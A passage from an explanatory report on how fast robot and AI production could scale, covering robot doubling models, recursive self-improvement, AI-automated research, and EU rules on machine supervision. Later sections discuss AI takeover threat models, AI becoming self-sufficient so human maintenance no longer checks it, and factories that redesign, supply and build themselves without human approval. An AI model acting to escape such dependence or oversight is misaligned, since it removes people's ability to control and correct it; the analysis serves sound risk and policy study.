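Cheap AI labour might then halve the cost of a robot, cutting the estimate to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first. One reason to doubt it is that a wage measures what somebody will pay for an hour of work, not how many robots that hour can produce. A robot that earns $240,000 packing boxes adds to the number of robots only if its owner can buy more with the money, and the price of robots would rise if everybody tried to buy them at once.

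The paper calls itself a "rough research note" and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods. Its estimate of the initial doubling time also varies, from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at some point doubled about every two years.

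Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Using data on other industries, they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock of robots. If it takes three doublings, the figure for the whole economy, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The doubling time would fall to a week in just under six years. They think doubling times of days or weeks might be the limit, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

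### What limits robot production now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from current factories and suppliers. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it starts from a very small number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. But it has not slowed yet. In the first half of 2026, UBTECH alone sold about as many humanoids as all manufacturers made in 2025, though most were small models.

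If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would be enormous, but output could not rise sharply until new factories opened. Building a factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes more than two years, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, which is large but not impossible.

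The component that most limits humanoid output is the precision reducer, the gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, among others. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach this limit in two and a half years. The real limit is lower because other industries also need reducers. Torque sensors and encoders, which measure a joint's position, would limit output at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Batteries, cameras and ordinary bearings would not limit it even at much higher volumes.

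Reducers are vitamin parts in NASA's sense, but their supply can grow. They require accuracy to within micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and suppliers can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could plausibly increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. However, dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

Their forecast assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Past emergencies suggest similar or higher figures. American fighter plane production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it.

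Reaching 5 to 10 million would mean doubling output every six to eight months, faster than the one year Davidson and Hadshar estimate. Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. Humanoids are a tiny part of world industry, so their makers can grow quickly by drawing on existing steel, machine tools and workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly industry as a whole could double. Once robots make up a large share of industry, they can't keep multiplying faster than the industry that supplies them.

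Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories throughout, and expect capable robots to shorten their timelines only after the first few waves of production. Their numbers are therefore useful for estimating how an industrial explosion might start, but don't show how fast it could become.

### Production against retirement

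Robots also wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoids as a population with births and deaths. They separate the robots that human-run industry makes from those that robots themselves make. For the second kind, their equation for the stock of robots *a* is:

growth per year = *a* × (*r* × exp(*K* × *a*) − *δ*)

Here *r* is the gross production rate, the number of new robots that each existing robot adds per year. *δ* is the retirement rate, the share of robots that go out of service each year. *K* measures feedback, or how much more or less productive each robot becomes as the stock grows.

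Without feedback, *K* is zero and the stock sustains itself only if *r* is greater than *δ*. For example, if 100,000 of a million robots retire each year, *δ* is 10%. If the robots build 50,000 new ones a year (*r* = 5%), the stock shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. If they build 200,000 (*r* = 20%), it grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years.

Maintenance affects the result through the retirement rate *δ*, because better upkeep lengthens a robot's average service life, 1/*δ*. The table shows the result for better and worse upkeep.

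| Average service life | Gross production 5% a year | 20% a year | 80% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | halves in 4.6 years | stays constant | doubles in 1.2 years |
| 10 years | halves in 14 years | doubles in 6.9 years | doubles in 1.0 years |
| 20 years | stays constant | doubles in 4.6 years | doubles in 0.9 years |

At a production rate of 20%, the quality of maintenance determines whether the stock of machines grows at all, but it hardly matters at 80%, which is roughly the rate that Davidson and Hadshar's estimate implies.

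Repair takes up working time too. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a shorter account of the lunar factory, treat repair as separate from replication and growth because it adds neither new machines nor mass. Suppose better maintenance extends a robot's life from 10 years to 20. At a production rate of 20% a year, this speeds up growth if maintenance takes less than a quarter of the robots' working time. At 80% a year, the limit falls to about 6%. When the stock of robots is growing fast, it might therefore be better to scrap broken machines and build new ones, if enough parts are available.

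If it cannot, maintenance becomes valuable again. Suppose suppliers can make reducers for only 500,000 humanoids a year. If each robot lasts ten years, the world's stock can never exceed 5 million, however productive the robots are. Extending that life to 20 years would raise the limit to 10 million, unless the reducers are the parts that wear out.

Zaccone and colleagues use a constant retirement rate, which leaves out shared faults like those that stopped Toyota and AWS. A shared fault that destroyed 30% of all robots once every ten years would add about 3.6 percentage points to the average yearly loss. In the example with a seven-year doubling time, doubling would then take nearly 11 years.

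Feedback can move the threshold. Suppose *r* is 5%, *δ* is 10%, and each additional billion robots makes every robot about 10% more productive (*K* = 0.1, with *a* in billions). A small stock still shrinks, but one above 6.9 billion would grow by itself. If *K* is −0.1 and *r* is 20%, the stock grows at first and then levels off at 6.9 billion. Shortages of materials or energy would limit growth in this way.

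Nobody has measured *r* or *K* for humanoids, and Zaccone and colleagues set robot-made production to zero in their baseline. The threshold without feedback is also close to a truism, since any population grows when births exceed deaths. It is useful for deciding what to measure, which is how many new robots the work of existing robots adds each year and how long robots last. Neither UBTECH nor XPENG has published these figures.

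Zaccone and colleagues' baseline starts with a billion humanoids in 2050, a figure from a market forecast, and reaches only about 4 billion by 2100, well below the number of people. To match the human population by then, robot-made production would have to exceed retirement by about 3% a year from 2050, or 13% gross if robots last ten years. When they varied their assumptions, the required gross rate was mostly between 9.5% and 34%, and service life was among the factors that affected it most. Matching the human population by 2050 would take growth of 73.5% a year for 25 years, which they present as a stress test, not a forecast.

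### Materials, energy and other inputs

The main objection to rapid doubling is that, besides existing robots, building new ones takes ore, land, electricity and time, some of which are hard to multiply.

Energy sets a minimum doubling time. Current solar panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. At that rate, an industry that ran only on solar power and used all of it to make new panels could double in about eight months. If it used half its power for panels and the rest for robots, factories and mines, doubling would take about 17 months. This limit would not apply at first, when the industry could draw on existing power stations. Better technology could also lower it. Physics allows much faster doubling, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double within days on sunlight alone.

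Total energy supply is a stricter limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could power 100 trillion humanoids that each used 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a billion times the number built so far, but they acknowledge that their calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, which start from a much larger base. World industry already uses roughly 5 trillion watts. In the example where the doubling time falls to a week, the stock first grows about 130,000-fold. If all of industry grew that much at today's efficiency, it would need over three times as much power as the earth receives from the sun.

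Robots may also be unable to speed up some steps in building a factory, such as getting permits or doing test runs that have to last a certain time. If a factory takes 12 months to build and these steps take two of them, robots that do the rest ten times as fast would cut the total to three months, and infinitely fast robots would cut it only to two.

Economists make a related point about complementary inputs, which are worth most when used together. Adding robots without adding ore or land raises output by less and less. Suppose doubling the robots while everything else stays fixed raises output by 52% instead of 100%. The doubling time then grows by about a third with each doubling of the stock, so after ten doublings an initial doubling time of one year would become 16 years. However, the learning effect that Davidson and Hadshar describe would cut the cost of a robot to about a tenth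 over the same ten doublings, and the doubling time would end up at only about 1.6 years. The disagreement is therefore largely about which effect is stronger, and nobody has good data on either for robots.

Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources will not be the bottleneck. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. This is true of the last two centuries, but for most of history before that, scarce farmland held back growth. Modern economies have also had much more time to adjust than a fast-growing robot industry would have. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in 23 years, which is long enough to find and open new mines, a process that often takes more than a decade. An industry that doubled every year would need about a thousand times as much material after ten years,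 unless it used material far more efficiently. Resource limits are therefore a weak objection to the first few doublings of a small robot industry, but a much stronger one to the tenth doubling of all industry.

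## Whether self-building factories amount to recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, or its successor, in ways that make the next improvement easier. A stock of robots that doubles every year does not meet this definition if no robot gets better. Factories that build factories could still speed up recursive self-improvement by supplying chips and electricity.

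### Repair, copying, improvement and recursion

Suppose a plant has 100 robots, each of which builds one new robot a year. The table shows four things that could happen there, only the last of which is recursive self-improvement.

| Activity | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | A broken machine works again | Five broken robots go back to work |
| Copying | The number of machines | 100 robots become 200 |
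| Improving a design | How well each machine works | Each robot builds 1.2 robots a year instead of one |
| Improving the improver | How easily later improvements come | The software that found the better design finds the next one in half the time |

A robot-making plant such as FANUC's mainly does copying. Its robots help to build better models, but people design them.

A plant that tunes its own process improves the design of that process. For example, software might try different cutting speeds and keep the fastest one that still produces good parts. Output rises, but the software is no better at searching than before, and its next gain will probably be smaller because it has already found the easy gains.

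An AI system that designs chips for its successor comes closest to recursive self-improvement. It qualifies only if the better chips lead to faster design work, either because the successor is a better designer or because somebody uses the savings for more design. Otherwise the process stops after one improvement.

It is harder to say whether the learning effect described in the previous section, which makes robots cheaper as their numbers grow, counts as recursive self-improvement. If the number of robots has to double three times for each halving of their cost, the tenth halving takes as many doublings as the first. The improvements come sooner because there are more robots, even though nothing has become better at improving them.

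Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people also use the term inconsistently. In its loosest sense, it means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, including machine tools, which people have used to make better machine tools since the nineteenth century. Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, use a much stricter definition, under which the technology must have fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

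### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

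This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 100% more capable, the successor designs one that is 50% more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is more than about 4.8 times as capable as the first. Cunningham and colleagues object more generally that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

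Good's argument is about designing machines, but they also have to be built. If each new design needs a chip plant that takes two years to build, finishing the design in an afternoon doesn't shorten those two years. A self-copying factory has the opposite limitation, since it can build but not design. A machine that designs and a factory that copies itself could do much more together than either could alone.

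### Which steps AI already performs

In the full loop, better AI software produces better chip designs, factories make more of the chips, and new power stations and data centres keep them running. The extra computing power is then used to train better AI. So far, AI has contributed mainly to the software and the chip designs.

In May 2025, Google announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write programs. Other software scores each program, and the agent builds on the best ones in the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent sped up one calculation in Gemini's own training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. An AI system had therefore made its own successors slightly faster to train. But judging from these figures, the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved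 no more than that.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. This is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but is only a small step towards explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, ordinary growth adds 0.7% in about two days.

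Before AlphaEvolve, Google had used another AI system, AlphaChip, to lay out circuits in three generations of its AI chips, called TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. Human designers checked the change, and other design software found the same saving independently.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google had built it into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had taken people months. Google hasn't published how much faster or cheaper AlphaEvolve has made the new chips. In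 July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

AI has done much less of the physical work. The company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of chip manufacturing several-fold, but people still have to build and run the plant. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss how much of that work AI could take over. Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to automate it because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees. Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks. He thinks they keep people partly because machines sometimes need fixing, which takes very specific knowledge.

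Power and data centres also depend on construction. AlphaEvolve improved a model that helps plan the flow of electricity through a grid, so that it found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. This could help operators use a grid better, but new power stations would still have to be built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

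Forethought expects physical growth to be slower at first than growth in AI software. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Machines also take much longer to copy than software. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

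### How much AI research is automated

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI does a fast-growing share of their research. All the figures in the table are self-reported. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, and Cunningham and colleagues relay the rest.

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | Rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More code does not necessarily mean more progress |
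| Anthropic: how often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Choosing well is only part of research |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| OpenAI: share of research computing used for internal coding by AI | Rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | It measures use, not results |

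The 100-fold increase is particularly hard to interpret without the starting share. It could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

People still supervise the work that Claude leads. In September, OpenAI (2026) said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

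### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Progress in software speeds up by itself if:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. Research effort must therefore double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. The third term is about 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the pace, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research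 effort, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate takes a gain of about 15% per point.

In early 2025, when Claude scored 16 index points lower, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Compounded over those 16 points, this gives an estimated actual gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%, and people or extra computers would have to supply the rest.

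The fourfold gain is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points would average only about 4% per point. But that average could hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort has also been growing tenfold a year, the threshold goes back to 15%. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the feedback wasn't self-sustaining on average over this period, but it can't rule out that the feedback is self-sustaining now or soon will be.

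Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI cut that step's computing power to zero, the total would halve and then stop falling. This seems a realistic worry because systems like AlphaEvolve need a way to score each result automatically, and it is easier to score the speed of a calculation than a new idea about how models should learn.

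The 15% threshold also assumes constant computing power, so it leaves out the effect of factories. Cunningham and colleagues set out a fuller condition that includes economic feedback, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computing power, but they don't estimate it. On the figures above, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, against a threshold of 1. If two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, economic feedback would make up the difference once each index point raised the output that pays for computing power by about 4%.

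AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which is probably more than this requires, although better models explain only part of that growth. A single company can use its revenue to buy more chips, but if all AI companies do so at once, they mostly drive up the price unless chip plants and power supplies expand too. Self-building factories would matter most here because they could turn money into computing power more quickly.

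Forecasts of acceleration vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled generalist forecasters 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Only part of the gap is disagreement, because the questions differ and the METR study is over a year old.

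### When machines no longer need human repairers

Extra computing power is one reason for concern about self-building factories. Forethought also argues that a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage, and that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

Another reason is that automated repair would remove a practical check on AI. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and mine raw materials. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes watching for the point at which this dependence ends. A self-sufficient AI population could survive and keep growing even if every human died. Cotra argues that AI systems would need this ability before they could drive humanity extinct and continue afterwards.

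Cotra and Lee disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate is about 50 years.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing designs far more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, and that robots break down too often. He gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week.

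Suppose every robot breaks down after seven days of work and another robot needs a day to fix it. Each robot is then out of action for one day in eight and spends a seventh of its working time on repairs, which leaves about 75% of its time for anything else. If a repair takes seven days of work, the robots spend all their working time repairing one another. Robots can therefore be self-sufficient only if each one does more work between breakdowns than its repair requires, with enough time left over to make spare parts.

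Workers' knowledge could be just as hard to replace. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

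Lee's view fits today's factories better, including FANUC's, where repairs still seem to depend on people. But today's factories are weaker evidence about the next ten years, when both robots and AI could improve a lot.

An AI population could be a concern even if it still needed a few people. Cotra thinks a civilisation of AI systems and robots could plausibly manage with only thousands of human workers, directed by AIs. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because many jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

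Human maintenance is also a slow check on an AI system. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years, though a fault in the cooling or power supply could stop the data centre much sooner. The need for human maintenance would restrain the system only if technicians refused to make repairs, and technicians whose employer profits from the system have little reason to refuse.

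Human labour also gives people broader influence. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could gradually lose control over its economy and institutions without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Companies and governments have reason to care about people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. That reason would weaken if machines did the work and generated the income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible outcome in which people lose paid work until they can no longer afford basic necessities.

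A strike by maintenance technicians can stop a highly automated factory today, but it would have little effect on one that repairs itself. The technicians would lose this leverage even if the machines never improved, so gradual disempowerment doesn't require recursive self-improvement.

However, these scenarios depend on how society reacts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, points out that both assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That is debatable, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, protest and block construction, as the cancelled data centres show. But they would have to resist while they still had enough influence to make a difference.

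### What would make an ordinary factory a case for concern

Most automated factories are nowhere near recursive self-improvement. A thousand copies of a factory have the same flaws as the first, and they are no better at designing the next one. Factories are also slow to build and hard to hide. They need land, permits, suppliers and a large electricity connection, so a government has time to find them and can cut off their power. An improvement to software inside an existing data centre is much harder to notice. But a government may not want to stop a factory. Forethought expects huge incentives to build them, from cheap goods to military power.

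An automated factory would become much more worrying if it had three abilities at once. First, it could redesign the next generation of machines and their control software, rather than only adjusting settings within limits people had chosen. Second, it could obtain its own parts, energy and computing power, so nobody could stop it by withholding supplies. Third, it could start building each new generation without a person's approval.

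Each of these capabilities is fairly harmless alone. Engineers already use AI to improve designs, and purchasing software can reorder parts automatically. A factory that copies an approved design without asking for permission each time is an ordinary production line. Combining them is more dangerous, partly because later generations inherit mistakes. Suppose each new design has a 2% chance of introducing a serious hidden flaw. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 18%. If human review catches 80% of these flaws, the chance falls to about 4%. Every machine built to a flawed design would share the flaw, so they could all fail from the same cause.

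FANUC, UBTECH and XPENG have not described giving any of these powers to their plants. AlphaEvolve has some authority over design, but Google's engineers choose the problems and check the results, and other companies manufacture the chips. AI research is closer to the worrying case than robot factories are, because AI systems already help develop their successors, although people still supervise them.

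Approval is also a weaker safeguard if the reviewer can't understand the change. Engineers can test whether a rewritten chip circuit does the same job as the old one, even if its design is counterintuitive. A new robot controller is harder to approve because it is supposed to behave differently from the old one, and no test can cover every situation it will meet.

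## How much human supervision to require: European law and formal decision rules

European law allows factories to run machines with nobody watching, as long as the machines don't endanger people. The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

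The Regulation covers new machines sold in the EU, including imports, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers. It rarely requires a supervisor. An automatic machine may restart after a stop without a person's approval if this creates no hazard. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger someone, the machine must give a warning by light or sound. Designers must also limit the need for people to intervene and avoid creating monitoring work that requires long concentration.

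These rules are meant to protect health and safety and, in some cases, property and the environment. They are not meant to prevent lost production, such as when a full disk stops 14 car plants without hurting anybody.

### Machines that learn and machines that move

The Regulation has extra requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means machines that change how they act by learning:

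- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in behaviour after the sale.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must record data on the decisions of its safety software, and somebody must keep the data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

A grinding robot could therefore learn to work faster, but not to reach beyond its defined space or stop closer to a person than is safe.

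Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the Regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. A robot that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. A camera system that learned from examples before it was sold and never changes afterwards is a less clear case. Intertek thinks the term covers far more than many engineers assume.

AI agents that do repairs raise a related problem. Ordinary repairs do not require a new safety assessment. But anyone who changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan must assess it again before it goes back into service if the change creates a hazard that needs significant new protection. An agent that rewrites a robot's control program overnight could make such a change without anybody noticing. The company running the agent would presumably be responsible.

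Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless carts, can have a remote supervisor. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position, which makes this supervision on the loop. The machine must also stay in a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

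### Which products need outside assessment

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such safety systems built in. For these machines, the outside body has to assess only the learning safety system.

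Whether the manufacturer needs an outside assessment therefore depends on what the software does. A learning camera system needs one if it stops the robot when a person comes near, but not if it only helps the robot find parts in a bin.

A second, longer list covers products that need a stricter procedure than usual, though not always an outside assessor. Many entries apply only to machines that people load or unload by hand, such as certain metal presses, so automating that work can reduce the assessment a machine needs. This makes sense for protecting workers' hands, but it leaves nobody checking whether an unstaffed factory can recover from a fault.

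### Protection that works without a supervisor

A supervisor can do little about a robot arm that is about to hit somebody. An arm moving at two metres a second travels two metres in the one second a supervisor might need to notice and press a button. The European Union therefore treats emergency stops as a backup to other protection, not a substitute for it.

Guards and automatic devices provide the main protection. One such device is a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them. If a component of an automatic device fails or is missing, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Control system faults and the loss of power or a network connection must not create a hazard.

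More detailed requirements appear in technical standards such as ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, which grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. Its second-highest grade allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and its highest allows less than one per ten million. In the more demanding designs, no single fault may disable the safety function, and designers must also guard against common-cause failures. Ordinary production controllers do not usually meet these requirements, so manufacturers tend to add a separate safety controller that can cut power to the motors regardless of the production program's commands.

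Separation matters because, as with backup servers, a backup can't help if the fault that disables the main system also disables the backup. If the production controller gives a dangerous command once in ten years and the protective device independently misses one in 1,000, a dangerous movement occurs once in 10,000 years. If 1% of the controller's faults also disable the device, one occurs about once in 900 years.

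A learned safety function is hard to verify to this standard by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per million hours requires about three million hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine running continuously. This is a good reason to require an outside assessment, and perhaps an even better reason to keep learned software out of the last line of protection.

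### Article 14 of the AI Act and the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a supervisor. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

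- understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A person on the loop can normally meet these requirements without approving every action, if they have enough information and a working stop control.

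However, Article 14 no longer applies directly to factory machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply. According to the online legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

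| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including some employment decisions |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for AI in some other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Requirements equivalent to Article 14 for machinery |

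*Digital Omnibus on AI*, another page of the same guide, states that the second and third dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. For up to 18 months, machinery will therefore have rules on self-evolving behaviour but perhaps no full equivalent of Article 14. EUROGIP notes that the legislators meant to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

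Under the new arrangement, manufacturers may have to make supervision possible while factories have no matching duty to provide a capable supervisor, unless workplace safety law imposes one. The Commission must carry over Article 14, along with duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

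The amendments also narrowed which AI counts as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) treats AI as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for automation, better performance or quality checks unrelated to safety does not meet this definition. Much of the AI in a lights-out factory would probably not meet it either. A maintenance agent sold to save energy might also be excluded, even if one of its mistakes could overheat a chiller.

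### Separating failure from harm: Knight Capital

None of these laws gives a number for how much supervision is enough. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a way to calculate one:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average loss when harm occurs

In a factory, a wrong work order is a failure, but it does harm only if a person or machine carries it out. Testing makes such failures less likely, and supervision makes them less likely to cause harm. The level of automation, from 0 to 1, is the highest of three scores, for how much authority the machine has, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. The best level minimizes the total of operating costs, supervision costs and expected loss.

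Their main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the firm installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before people stopped it. Srivastava and Sah set the level of automation at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million, then calculate from the loss that the probability of failure was 0.98. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last applies the same formula to both improvements together.

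| Scenario | P(failure) | P(harm, given a failure) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it happened | 0.98 | 0.9 | $440 million |
| More supervision | 0.98 | 0.15 | $74 million |
| Better testing | 0.1 | 0.9 | $45 million |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.15 | $7.5 million |

The 0.98 is not a real estimate, because an expected loss is an average over many software releases and the $440 million is the cost of one failed release. The same failure could have happened if only one release in 1,000 failed, and the expected loss would then be $450,000 per release.

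The values used for the probability of harm are also doubtful. In the first row of the table, the level of automation and the probability of harm are both 0.9. With more supervision, the level is 0.3 but the probability is 0.15. If the probability were also 0.3, the expected loss would be $147 million, twice the figure in the table. In another example, Srivastava and Sah use a probability of 0.15 for a level of 0.1.

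They conclude that Knight should have moved money from improving accuracy to supervision. Better testing looks like the stronger option on their own figures, but the comparison means little without the cost of each.

The case for some supervision holds despite these problems. Suppose a firm releases software 100 times a year, a harmful failure costs $500 million, and supervision reduces the probability that a failure causes harm from 0.9 to 0.15. If supervision costs $1 million a year, it pays for itself when more than about one release in 37,500 fails. At $5 million, the top of the range that Srivastava and Sah suggest, the threshold is one in 7,500. A firm can judge that its failure rate is probably above these thresholds without estimating it precisely.

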